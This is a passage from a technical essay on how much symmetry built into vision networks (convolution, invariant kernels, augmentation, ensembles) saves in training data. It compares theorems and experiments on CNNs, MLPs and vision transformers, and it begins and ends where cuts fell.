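where dim A is the number of independent weight patterns that average to zero over the group. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, and quarter-turns move them around in 196 sets of four. An invariant predictor must give the four pixels of a set the same weight, which leaves it 196 free weights and makes dim A equal to 588. With 1,785 training images and σ² = 1, ordinary least squares has an error of 0.784 beyond the unavoidable noise. Averaging removes 0.588 of that and leaves 0.196, a quarter of the original.

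Mei and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of an ordinary kernel predictor after training barely helps when images have many pixels. With limited data, such a predictor captures only the simple part of the true function. The simple part of an invariant function is itself invariant, so averaging has almost nothing to remove, and the remaining error comes from the parts the predictor failed to learn. A predictor whose kernel is invariant from the start does better because it can learn more of the function from the same data.

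### How many examples a symmetry saves

Mei and colleagues derived how many fewer examples a kernel needs to learn an invariant polynomial when shift invariance is built in. They let the number of pixels d and the number of examples grow together, and drew images uniformly from a sphere or from all patterns of +1 and −1. For a polynomial of degree k, an ordinary kernel needs more than about dᵏ examples, while a shift-invariant kernel needs about dᵏ⁻¹, which is fewer by a factor of d. For example, learning a sum of products of neighbouring pixels, which has degree 2, in images of 784 pixels takes on the order of 600,000 examples without the symmetry and 800 with it, ignoring constant factors.

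Real images depart from these assumptions, because most of their variation lies in a few coarse patterns. Mei and colleagues tested the prediction on handwritten digits shifted at random with wrap-around. The invariant kernel needed far fewer examples to reach the same error. They then repeated the test keeping only the strongest frequency components of the images, varying the number kept from 20 to 784. The reduction in examples grew roughly in proportion to the number of components at first, then levelled off because the weaker ones contributed little variation.

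For finite groups in general, the cleanest result comes from Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*. They assume that the inputs fill a smooth, closed space of dimension d, that the true function is exactly invariant, and that it has s derivatives, with s greater than d/2. The error of invariant kernel regression is then at most proportional to

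(σ² · V / n)^(s/(s + d/2)),

where V is the volume of the space that remains when each orbit shrinks to a single point. A finite group divides V by the number of its members, which has the same effect as multiplying n by that number. With quarter-turns, each labelled image is worth four. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no other method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

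The quarter-turns give four times as many effective examples but reduce the error bound by a smaller factor, between 2 and 4, because the exponent lies between ½ and 1 when s exceeds d/2. This result holds only for extremely smooth functions. For images of 784 pixels scaled to equal length, the condition on s requires nearly 400 derivatives.

*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) also treats much rougher functions, restricted only in that their output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the image. For these functions, the error falls as n^(−2/(d+1)). With 784 pixels, halving the error takes about 10¹¹⁸ times as many examples, and a fourfold increase in effective examples lowers it by about 0.35%. The method approaches even that fourfold increase only as the data grows, and the multiplier is smaller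 with fewer examples. Symmetry alone therefore does not make vision learnable from a realistic number of images. The true function must also have other structure that the learner can exploit.

In the theorem of Tahmasebi and Jegelka, a continuous group can improve the exponent itself, because it lowers the effective dimension d by up to the dimension of the group. Suppose the inputs are points on a globe and the answer doesn't change when the globe spins on its axis. Only latitude matters, so d falls from 2 to 1. For a function with two derivatives, the error then falls as n^(−4/5) instead of n^(−2/3). Ignoring constants, the invariant method's error is smaller by a factor of 2.5 at a thousand examples and 6.3 at a million. The effect is much weaker for images, since rotation in the plane removes only one dimension out of hundreds.

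In these formulas, when the group is finite, both learners' errors shrink to zero as data grows, so the absolute gap between them closes, as Sutton expects. But the ordinary learner still needs several times as much data to reach any given error, however small, which is closer to what the nativists Marcus and Zador expect. Whether the gap closes therefore depends partly on whether one compares errors or the amounts of data needed, which matters when interpreting scaling laws measured on real networks.

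### Why fully connected networks pay more

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved a sample-efficiency gap for networks themselves, rather than for kernels that stand in for them. Their result covers fully connected networks of any width and depth, trained with ordinary gradient descent from random Gaussian weights. Each input is a list of 2d random numbers, and the label is whether the left half has a larger sum of squares than the right half. To get below a certain fixed error, a fully connected network needs on the order of d² examples, while a two-layer convolutional network needs a constant number, regardless of d.

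The proof extends the observation that scrambling the pixels makes no difference to an MLP. Rotating the whole input space, which replaces each pixel with a mixture of all of them, also makes no difference if the network is trained by gradient descent from Gaussian weights. A fully connected network that can learn the task can therefore learn every rotated version of it from the same number of examples. Rotations of a d-dimensional space have d(d − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, so picking out the right version takes on the order of d² bits of information. Each label supplies at most one bit, so the network needs at least on the order of d² examples. A convolutional network doesn't have to search among these versions, because its wiring already distinguishes neighbouring inputs from distant ones.

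The task is artificial, and it is not invariant to shifts, because swapping the two halves of the input reverses the label. A network with complete shift invariance therefore could not solve it. The saving comes from local filters that share weights and from pooling their responses. Li and colleagues also trained networks on a similar problem with colour images, where the task was to tell whether the first colour channel was stronger than the second. The convolutional networks did consistently better on both random noise and real photographs.

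Many practitioners train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight separately. Scrambling the pixels doesn't affect such training, but general rotations do, and the proven gap shrinks. A fully connected network needs on the order of d examples, while a convolutional network needs a constant number. The task here is to distinguish two adjacent white pixels on a black strip from two white pixels with one black pixel between them. On a strip of 1,000 pixels, a fully connected network needs at least 100 examples to reduce its expected error to a quarter. With 12 examples, a convolutional network has a 99.9% probability of making no errors.

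These results show that a network without convolution needs more training examples, but only finitely many more. They do not cover a network trained on shifted copies of its examples. Making those copies uses the layout of the pixels, so scrambling the pixels would then affect learning. In the task with two white pixels, shifting one example of each kind to every position produces the entire data set, so an MLP that fits those copies also makes no errors.

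### Augmentation as averaging over orbits

*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2020) developed a general theory of this use of copies. Ordinary training minimises the total error over the images, and augmentation replaces each image's error in that total with the average error over its orbit. According to *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026), the 2020 paper showed that such averaging reduces both the variance of what is learned and the effective complexity of the set of functions the learner chooses from.

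In kernel regression, augmentation can match a built-in symmetry exactly. Mei and colleagues cite an earlier proof that an ordinary kernel trained on every transformed copy of every example yields the same function as an invariant kernel trained on the originals. On the ring, all five copies of a training strip get the same weight, so the prediction depends on the sum of their similarities to the new strip, and that sum stays the same however the new strip is shifted. The result holds for any data set, and the learned function is invariant on every input, including patterns that look nothing like the training examples.

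So this learner learns the same thing whether a symmetry enters through the architecture or through the data. But the data route needs a much larger table of similarities. For 10,000 images, including all 784 wrap-around shifts of each one increases the table from 10⁸ entries to about 6 × 10¹³.

### Why an ensemble becomes symmetric

A finite neural network trained on augmented data has no such guarantee, but the average of many networks does. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, and Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, proved versions of this result. An ensemble here is a collection of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights, whose outputs one averages. Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*,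 give a proof that runs roughly as follows for an MLP and quarter-turns:

1. Turning the input image has the same effect on the output as rearranging the weights of the first layer.
2. Random starting weights are as likely in one arrangement as in another, so every starting network has an equally likely twin with its weights turned.
3. The augmented data set contains all four turns of each image, so it looks the same to both twins, and training preserves the relation between them.
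4. After training, one twin's output for an upright image therefore equals the other's output for the turned image. Averaged over all starting weights, the outputs for the two images are the same.

The average over all possible starting weights is exactly invariant throughout training, even for test images unlike the training images, such as a photograph of an unfamiliar object or pure noise. A finite ensemble comes close to this average. The guarantee covers only consistency, so an ensemble can give the same wrong answer for all four rotations of an unfamiliar object.

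A single member can violate the symmetry because it has only its own starting weights, and its twin is a different network. Huang and colleagues measured this effect in networks they had trained on quarter-turned photographs. For each test image, they found the most common prediction across the four orientations and recorded the share of orientations that produced it. This share averaged 87.9% for a large CNN on CIFAR-100, a data set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 88.7% for a vision transformer on 100 classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

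Training many networks takes a lot of compute, so Huang and colleagues asked whether one training run could supply the averaging. Near the end of training, the random choice of examples keeps the weights jittering around a good solution. Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from several moments in this phase into a single network. If the solution is symmetric, the jitter has a symmetric part and a non-symmetric part, and averaging shrinks both. For very wide, well-trained networks, Huang and colleagues derived a lower bound on how much more this averaging reduces the non-symmetric part of the error than the total error. For quarter-turns, the bound is at most 4/3.

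In the experiments, self-agreement rose to 96.1% for the CNN and 96.0% for the transformer. It improved in every image test, even where accuracy fell. The error from asymmetry shrank 1.14 to 5.09 times as much as the total error. The ratio was smallest for an MLP, the kind of network closest to the theory, and largest for a deep CNN that violates several of the theory's assumptions. Averaging thus makes a trained network more symmetric, but the theory explains the size of the effect only in the simplest cases.

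### Where the assumptions fail

Nearly all of these theorems assume that the designer has chosen the right symmetry. A wrong choice causes error that more data cannot remove. Suppose half the images are 6s and the other half are the same images rotated by 180°, which people read as 9s. The network must output 1 for a 6 and 0 for a 9. A predictor that is invariant to 180° rotation must give the same output for both. It does best by outputting ½, which leaves a squared error of ¼ however many examples it sees, while an unconstrained learner can bring its error down to zero. A wrong symmetry may still help while data is scarce, which fits Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge helps systems early and limits them later.

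Approximate symmetries are harder to analyse. Bietti and colleagues showed that they can reduce the number of training examples needed by an amount similar to that for a group, when the true function is the average of another function over a set of small deformations. The set doesn't have to be a group, so it could include tilts of a few degrees without half-turns. Bouyahia and colleagues studied how far augmentation should go. Their bounds depend on the largest change that the transformations make to an image. Small changes barely reduce the learner's dependence on individual training examples. Large changes reduce it more, but the learner then trains on images unlike the real ones. They also cite work showing that augmentation can improve accuracy on some classes while lowering it on others.

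The kernel results also leave out feature learning. A kernel's similarity scores are fixed in advance, whereas a network of ordinary width changes its internal representation as it trains. Li and colleagues cite proofs that trained networks can solve certain tasks with fewer examples than kernel methods, so the value of a symmetry for kernels may not carry over to networks. It could be smaller if gradient descent by itself favours nearly invariant solutions on many symmetric tasks, whatever the architecture, which Elesedy and Zaidi note is possible. Empiricists hope for something close to this, and bounds based only on the complexity of a set of functions cannot rule it out.

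The kernel equivalence and the ensemble theorem both require every training image to appear under every transformation in the group. Engineers usually sample a few random transformations instead, and ordinary photographs show many objects in only some poses. In the experiment by Perin and Deny, upright copies of one digit are missing, so the training data is not equivalent for the twin networks, and the case needs a different theory.

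None of these theorems covers rotation in depth, because a single image doesn't determine how an object looks from other angles and so has no definite orbit to average over. The theorems therefore don't quantify the benefit of building in knowledge of how solid objects, such as chairs, look as they turn.

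## How much invariance convolution really provides

Azulay and Weiss (2018) found that moving a photograph by a single pixel can change a convolutional network's answer (*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*). Convolutional networks are often described as translation invariant by design, but this description fits an idealised network. For example, Kunihiko Fukushima, whose neocognitron was a forerunner of the CNN, wrote in the 1980s that moving a pattern had no effect at all on the network's final response. Marcus likewise credits convolution with making translation invariance innate.

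### What the architecture guarantees

Away from the borders, a convolution layer is equivariant to whole-pixel shifts. Classification needs invariance, so the network must discard position at some point without letting it influence the answer.

Azulay and Weiss describe a design that achieves this exactly. Every filter moves one pixel at a time, and the last step sums each feature map over all positions. As on the five-pixel ring, the sum stays the same when the object moves, even in an image unlike anything in the training set. They trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. It classified about 80% of them correctly, about as many as a similar network of the usual design, and one-pixel shifts never changed its classifications.

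This design needs too much computation for larger images. Ordinary CNNs depart from it by skipping pixels, padding the image at its borders and, in many older networks, ending in fully connected layers.

### Downsampling and aliasing

Most CNNs halve the resolution of their feature maps several times. This saves computation and lets later filters cover a larger part of the image. The simplest method is to keep every second value, which causes trouble with fine patterns. Take a ring of eight pixels with stripes one pixel wide:

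| | Stripes | Stripes shifted by one |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| Every second pixel | 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Sum of the kept pixels | 4 | 0 |
| Every second pixel after blurring | ½ ½ ½ ½ | ½ ½ ½ ½ |
| Sum after blurring | 2 | 2 |

Without blurring, the stripes turn into a uniformly bright or uniformly dark surface, depending on where they start. Adding up the values afterwards cannot undo this. The effect is called aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the sampling grid shows up as a coarser pattern that the image does not contain. The sampling theorem requires at least two samples per repeat of the finest pattern, and here the grid takes only one.

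A shift by two pixels does no harm, because the grid lands on the same stripes as before. In a deep network, exact equivariance holds only for shifts by a multiple of the factor by which the whole network reduces resolution. Azulay and Weiss give this factor as 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a CNN for classifying photographs. Exact equivariance therefore holds for one in 60 horizontal shifts and one in 60 vertical ones, or one in 3,600 combinations of the two.

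The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before sampling. In the table, blurring replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The result no longer depends on the shift, but blurring also removes the stripes.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added blurring to max-pooling, a common downsampling step that keeps the largest value in each window. With windows of two pixels, max-pooling turns 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 0 1, but shifting the input by one pixel gives 1 1 1 1. Zhang took the maximum at every position, blurred the results and then dropped every second value. This gives ½ 1 ½ 1 for the original input and ¾ ¾ ¾ ¾ for the shifted one. The two outputs still differ, but both add up to 3, compared with 2 and 4 without blurring.

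Zhang measured consistency, which is how often a network gives the same answer for two random shifts of the same image. The strongest blur raised consistency from 88.1% to 98.1% for a VGG-family CNN trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted copies. For ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, trained on ImageNet, blurring raised consistency by at most 2.1 percentage points. It also raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although blurring removes information.

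Blurring can still fail because networks apply nonlinear steps afterwards. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a blurred bright pixel gives the samples 0 4 4 0, or 1 6 1 0 if the pixel moves by one place. Both sets of samples add up to 8. But a unit that responds only to values above 5 responds only to the second set, so the totals after this step differ.

In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020), Chaman and Dokmanić avoided the problem by comparing the possible sampling grids for each image and keeping the pixels on the grid with the strongest responses. For the stripes, this method always keeps the bright pixels, so both versions give 1 1 1 1. The invariance is exact for whole-pixel shifts that wrap around the image.

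*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) tested these remedies on four ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. With ordinary downsampling, consistency was 89% to 92%. Blurring raised it to between 96.5% and 98.1%, and adaptive sampling raised it to 100%. The paper's own method, which describes each feature map relative to the position of its largest value, also reached 100% and raised the accuracy of the 18-layer network from 92.0% to 95.5%. But its layer takes about ten times as long to compute as max-pooling.

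A network that is perfectly consistent across shifts can still give wrong answers. When Singh and colleagues turned the test photographs upside down, their network still gave each one the same answer at every shift, but its accuracy fell from 95.0% to 49.7%.

### Borders that reveal position

A filter at the edge of an image needs values for pixels that do not exist. The usual solution is zero padding, which treats everything outside the image as zero. This gives a network a way to detect absolute position.

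For example, a filter might replace the value of each pixel in a five-pixel strip with that of its right-hand neighbour, treating pixels beyond both ends as zeros. A bright pixel at the right end, 0 0 0 0 1, gives 0 0 0 1 0. A bright pixel at the left end, 1 0 0 0 0, gives all zeros because its response would fall just outside the output. Taking the largest response, which normally discards position, therefore gives 1 for the right end and 0 for the left.

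Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that training finds such filters. They placed the same image patch in the top left or bottom right corner and trained a single 5 by 5 filter, followed by a global maximum, to tell the two apart, which it did perfectly. In deeper networks, the effect of the border spreads inwards with each layer. An 18-layer ResNet could still tell the two positions apart when they were 128 pixels from the border, which is farther than any pixel in a standard 224 by 224 input is from its nearest edge (at most 112 pixels).

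In another experiment, Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether networks use absolute position when the task doesn't require it. Each image contained a red and a green block, and the network had to report which was on the left. In the training images, the blocks were near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was on the left. One test set kept this arrangement and another reversed it.

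| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, reversed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With no padding or ordinary padding, the networks had mostly learned to distinguish top from bottom. The wider padding lets every filter weight pass over every pixel, so no response falls outside the output. That removed the shortcut and left the network to learn the intended rule.

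The same change helped with photographs when data was scarce. With 50 training images per ImageNet class, wider padding raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%. With the full data set, the two versions did about equally well, as both sides of the dispute would expect. Kayhan and van Gemert also note that position can be useful evidence, since photographs usually have the sky at the top.

### Final layers that read position

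Older CNNs, including AlexNet and the VGG family, end in fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position in the last feature map. On the five-pixel ring, a shift changes the filter's responses from 2 5 2 0 0 to 0 2 5 2 0. The output of a fully connected unit that reads only the first position then changes from 2 to 0. Any invariance in a fully connected unit has to come from training.

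Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the effects of architecture and training data on translation invariance. He placed handwritten digits in a frame of 40 by 40 pixels, moved them by up to 10 pixels in each direction, and mapped how much each shift changed the network's output. On these translation-sensitivity maps, 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the typical difference between two classes. He trained each of five small CNNs twice, once on 50,000 centred digits and once on four shifted copies each of 12,500 digits, so that both training sets were the same size.

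The training data affected invariance most. A network with one convolution layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, was more invariant than one with two convolution and two pooling layers, trained on centred digits. Extra depth helped only the networks trained on shifted digits. However, every network included a fully connected layer, so the experiment did not test the design that guarantees invariance by summing over all positions.

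### Learning at one location and recognising elsewhere

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, set a harder test. People who learn a new object in one part of their visual field can recognise it in others. To see whether CNNs can do the same, Biscione and Bowers trained seven networks on small images at the left edge of a black canvas until they classified at least 95% correctly, then tested them on the same images elsewhere on the canvas. The images came from five data sets, including digits, Japanese characters, clothing and three-dimensional objects.

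Nearly all the networks failed when they started from random weights. AlexNet and the basic VGG16 performed at chance. Only DenseNet-121, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones, did well on most of the data sets. Zhang's blurring and Kayhan and van Gemert's wider padding, which both leave the fully connected layers in place, improved another version of VGG16 only slightly. Averaging each feature map over all positions raised VGG16's accuracy to about 98%. ResNet-50 already averages this way but still failed. Its accuracy varied across the canvas in a checkerboard pattern, which Biscione and Bowers link to downsampling.

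Networks pretrained on ImageNet did better at new locations in every case. Biscione and Bowers suspected that the random cropping used in ImageNet training had taught them invariance by showing objects at many positions. To test this, they replaced ImageNet with simple images scattered across the whole canvas. After training on handwritten letters in this way, and then on digits at a single location, VGG16 recognised the digits across the canvas with 96.8% accuracy, so the invariance it had learned carried over to classes it had been trained on in only one place.

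The network acquired full invariance only when every class had appeared at every location during training. In one experiment, the canvas had nine areas and each contained only two of 18 letters. The network had received input everywhere, but it recognised each letter only in that letter's own area. In another experiment, the letters A to S appeared in three quarters of the canvas and T to Z in the remaining quarter. The network again failed to recognise letters outside their training areas.

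Later training could also destroy the invariance, which would be impossible if the architecture guaranteed it. Networks that had learned three-dimensional objects all over the canvas reached at least 95% accuracy. After further training on the same objects at one location, their accuracy across the canvas fell to 79.6%. Biscione and Bowers attribute the loss to catastrophic interference, in which new learning overwrites weights that an earlier ability depends on.

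These results support the empiricist claim that a network can learn a general spatial rule from examples. But every network in the study had convolution layers, so the study does not show how well a network without them would learn the rule.

### Photographs that differ by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss used 1,000 photographs to test six CNNs trained on ImageNet. They shifted each image by one pixel, without searching for a shift that would change the network's prediction. With crops like those used in training, the shift changed the top prediction of VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 for 5% to 14% of images. When they shrank the photographs to about 100 pixels and placed them on a black background, the rate rose to 11% to 29%.

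Azulay and Weiss attribute this rise to the habits of photographers. Downsampling alone does not explain it, because the networks were the same in both tests. ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are nearly all close-ups with the face in the centre. Azulay and Weiss measured how similar each test image was to its ten closest training images. One-pixel shifts hardly ever changed the networks' answer for the most similar images, but did so in nearly 30% of cases for the least similar. Random cropping had shown the networks many shifted images, yet the invariance they learned held mainly for pictures like those in the training set. Zhang's networks were more stable but followed the same pattern, changing their answer in up to 20% of cases for the least similar images.

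This favours the nativists' expectation that learned invariance fades outside the training conditions, but it is also compatible with the transfer that Biscione and Bowers found. They found that networks recognised simple items on a plain background after large shifts in position, usually with some errors, but did not test how stable each answer was as an item moved pixel by pixel.

Larger training sets have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) used a more realistic shift, in which one column of pixels leaves the image and a new one enters on the other side. A one-pixel shift left the predicted label unchanged 94.5% of the time for ResNet-50 and 97.6% for DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels. A CNN designed to avoid aliasing reached 99.1%, although it is perfectly invariant to wrap-around shifts.

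The networks' internal descriptions of the images were less stable than the labels they assigned. Shifman and Weiss used these descriptions to find the most similar picture to each image among 1,300 of the same class. At least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed the match for 38% of images with DINOv2 and 10% with the alias-free CNN, but the CNN classified images less accurately (74.9% against 84.1%).

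Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, avoided that loss of accuracy in a transformer that includes some convolution layers. The ordinary version classified 82.0% of ImageNet images correctly, but only 70.9% when an adversary chose the worst wrap-around shift of up to six pixels. The alias-free version scored 81.8% without such shifts and 81.3% with them. Training it took 487 hours instead of 69, mainly because the filtering steps run slowly on current hardware.

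Systems that answer questions about images also change their answers after small shifts. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) moved images sideways by up to 16 pixels, with wrap-around. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) changed its answer after 8% of the shifts, and at least one shift changed its answer for 19% of the images. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), Wani, Suglia and colleagues found similar rates of 6% and 17% for a small version of the newer Qwen3-VL. Larger models gave more correct answers but were no more stable. The shifts made 618 wrong answers correct and 694 correct answers wrong, so comparing overall accuracy would hide most of the changes.

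### Why rotation and scale have no such guarantee

Convolution repeats a filter at different positions, but not at different angles or sizes. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour responds to the edges of vertical stripes. After a quarter turn, the stripes are horizontal and every pixel equals its right-hand neighbour, so all the responses are zero, and adding them up over all positions cannot recover the stripes. Another filter may detect horizontal stripes, but an ordinary CNN does not tie the two filters' weights together or require later layers to treat the filters alike.

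Changes of scale cause a similar problem, because a filter that covers a whole eye in a distant face covers only part of it in a close-up. A 10° turn or a small enlargement also requires new values between the old pixels, while a whole-pixel shift only moves existing values. Shrinking an image permanently discards detail. When Azulay and Weiss enlarged a photograph on a black background by one pixel, the networks changed their answers about as often as when they moved it by one pixel.

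Designers can add rotated copies of the filters, but poor downsampling still hurts such networks. Singh and colleagues trained a rotation-equivariant CNN on rotated digits, and accuracy rose from 96.7% to 98.8% when they replaced its ordinary downsampling with their own method.

Without built-in symmetry, tolerance to tilting has to come from training, and it varies widely between models. Rosenfeld and colleagues tilted images by 30° in each direction. Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5-Vision changed 16% of its answers after tilting and 5% after sideways shifts. GPT-4o changed 8% in both cases. Some of the changes after tilting may have been correct, because the test included questions whose answers can depend on the image's orientation, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up.

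## Learning to see without convolution

Biscione and Bowers tested only networks with convolution layers, but other researchers have removed convolution. Most of them measured accuracy on ordinary photographs, which is only an indirect test of invariance. A network needs some tolerance to changes in position and size to score well, but it can score well even if its output changes when an object moves.

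### Fully connected networks that grow local filters

In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) took a CNN with one convolution layer followed by two fully connected layers and removed its constraints one at a time. Removing weight sharing gave a locally connected network, in which each first-layer unit still takes input from only a 9 by 9 pixel window but has its own weights. Removing the window as well gave an MLP. Neyshabur trained all three networks on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set), with data augmentation selected by an automatic search.

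The CNN classified 87.1% of the test images correctly, the locally connected network 85.9% and the MLP 78.6%. Locality therefore added about seven points and weight sharing about one. Weight sharing makes a convolution layer equivariant to shifts, but this test requires little shift invariance because objects in CIFAR-10 usually sit in the middle of the frame. In a set of deeper networks, weight sharing added nearly four points and locality more than 22.

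Neyshabur then asked whether an MLP could find the small windows by itself. The training method, β-LASSO, adds two operations to each ordinary training step. It moves every weight slightly towards zero, by an amount proportional to a setting λ, and then sets to zero any weight smaller than β times λ. With λ at 0.00001 and β at 50, that threshold is 0.0005. The method is motivated by a theorem that limits the gap between training and test error based on the number of bits needed to describe the network. A network with few nonzero weights can be described in fewer bits.

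β-LASSO raised the MLP's accuracy to 85.2%, within two points of the CNN. The surviving weights of a first-layer unit clustered in a small neighbourhood of the image, as in the locally connected network, although they skipped some of the pixels there. Ordinary training had left the filters dense.

Nothing in this method refers to space. It keeps few connections, and the photographs determine which ones. But the designer still helps, since the layer sizes came from the CNN, and Neyshabur got better results by setting a higher λ for the layer that replaced the convolution. The augmentation also depends on the layout of the pixels. The network learned locality but not weight sharing, which Neyshabur left for future work.

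### Why sharp edges matter

In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) also obtained repeated filters, using artificial images and no special training method. Each image was a random pattern of bright and dark blobs, 28 pixels wide, and every wrap-around shift of a pattern was as likely as the original. They trained an MLP with 100 hidden units to distinguish images with small blobs from those with blobs twice as large. Each training step used new images, so the network needed no augmentation, and it reached more than 98% accuracy.

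About half of the hidden units ended up with large weights in only one small region. Ingrosso and Goldt measured this with the inverse participation ratio,

Σwᵢ⁴ / (Σwᵢ²)²,

which is 1 if a unit has a single nonzero weight and 1/784 if all its 784 weights are equally large. The other units developed wave patterns that covered the whole image. In larger networks, the local filters resembled shifted copies of one another, and together they covered the image. A CNN trained on the same task learned filters of much the same shape.

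Shift symmetry in the data was not enough to produce local filters. In a control experiment, Ingrosso and Goldt used images with the same correlations between pixel pairs as the originals, but without the sharp edges. The MLP did almost as well on these images, but none of its filters became local.

Their explanation starts from a simplified network with a single unit. Averaged over the data, a small training step changes its weights w by

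a·**C**w + b·**T**(w, w, w),

where **C** is the table of pairwise correlations and **T** describes how pixels vary together in groups of four, beyond what the pairs already imply. The number a depends on the current weights, and b is fixed. In the blurry images, which follow a Gaussian distribution, **T** is zero and only **C** drives learning. The correlations in **C** depend on the distance between two pixels and not on where they are, so the patterns that **C** reinforces are waves that extend across the whole image. The strongest patterns in **T** are local, because an edge ties together several neighbouring pixels at once. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed the contribution of **T** from the equation, the local filter disappeared. Making the edges sharper made it more compact.

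An MLP can therefore learn something close to convolution if the data has shift symmetry and sharp edges. Photographs have plenty of edges, but Ingrosso and Goldt note that MLPs trained in the ordinary way to classify images do not develop this structure. Unlike photographs, their artificial data was exactly symmetric, and they used a lot of it. Their experiment with two-dimensional images used 40 million training images, each only 20 by 20 pixels.

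### Giving an MLP more data

With photographs, the alternative is to keep the training method the same and add data. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained MLPs on standard data sets with and without augmentation (random crops, mirror images and blends of two pictures). They also pretrained MLPs on about 12 million labelled photographs from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and trained them further on each smaller data set. The table compares the MLPs' test accuracy with that of ResNet-18, a small CNN.

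| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, no augmentation | 58.1% | 30.5% | 8.7% |
| MLP, augmentation | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.7% |
| Pretrained MLP, no augmentation in pretraining | 69.9% | 43.0% | 15.2% |
| Pretrained MLP, augmentation | 91.5% | 76.4% | 38.7% |
| Larger pretrained MLP, augmentation | 94.2% | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-18, augmentation, no pretraining | 93.2% | 75.6% | 69.7% |

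On CIFAR-10, the largest MLP slightly outperformed the CNN, but only after training on 12 million extra images, while the CNN trained on just 50,000. On ImageNet, the MLP was still far behind the CNN, partly because its images were shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and the CNN's were not.

An MLP pretrained on 12 million images without augmentation did worse on CIFAR-10 than one trained with augmentation on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that augmentation gives an MLP useful invariances as well as more data. The first-layer filters were also more local in networks trained with augmentation, which supports this conclusion.

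Even so, the MLPs had not learned to ignore position. When Bachmann and colleagues averaged the largest MLP's outputs over 100 random crops of each test image, its accuracy rose from 43.3% to 51.5% on ImageNet, but by only 1.3 points on CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference to objects in ImageNet often being off-centre. Averaging over crops roughly approximates averaging over an orbit, and it would improve accuracy little if the outputs were already the same for every crop.

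Bachmann and colleagues also measured how best to divide additional compute between training images and network size. For MLPs, the best number of images grew as the 0.65th power of compute, and the best network size as the 0.35th. With ten times the compute, an MLP should therefore be about 2.2 times as large and train on about 4.5 times as many images. Earlier research had found that transformer language models should increase data and size about equally, by a factor of roughly three for the same increase in compute. An MLP's lack of spatial structure thus increases its need for examples, as the theorems about fully connected networks would suggest.

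### Transformers that learn the layout of an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer and tested how its performance depends on the amount of training data. Trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, the base model, with 86 million weights, reached 77.9% accuracy, and a model more than three times as large reached 76.5%. Both were less accurate than the study's CNNs, which were ResNets. After pretraining on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 303 million labelled images, the larger transformer reached 87.8%, compared with 87.5% for the best ResNet pretrained on the same collection, and used about a fifteenth of the computing time.

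To find how much data transformers need to outperform convolutional networks, Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained both on random subsets of JFT-300M, using the same settings for every subset size. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet-50 of similar speed with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more.

The transformers also learned some geometry that was not built in. Their position codes started as random numbers that did not indicate which patches were neighbours. After training, nearby patches had similar codes, and so did patches in the same row or column. In the earliest layers, some of the attention was confined to the area around each patch, much as in a small filter, while some covered most of the image. Supplying two-dimensional coordinates in advance gave no benefit. In a test with five labelled images per class, accuracy was 64.2% with learned codes, 64.0%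 with two-dimensional ones and 61.4% with no position codes.

A transformer can learn from photographs how 196 patches fit together, but the designer has already grouped the 256 pixels inside each patch, so the model doesn't have to learn how those fit together.

### Closing the gap on ImageNet

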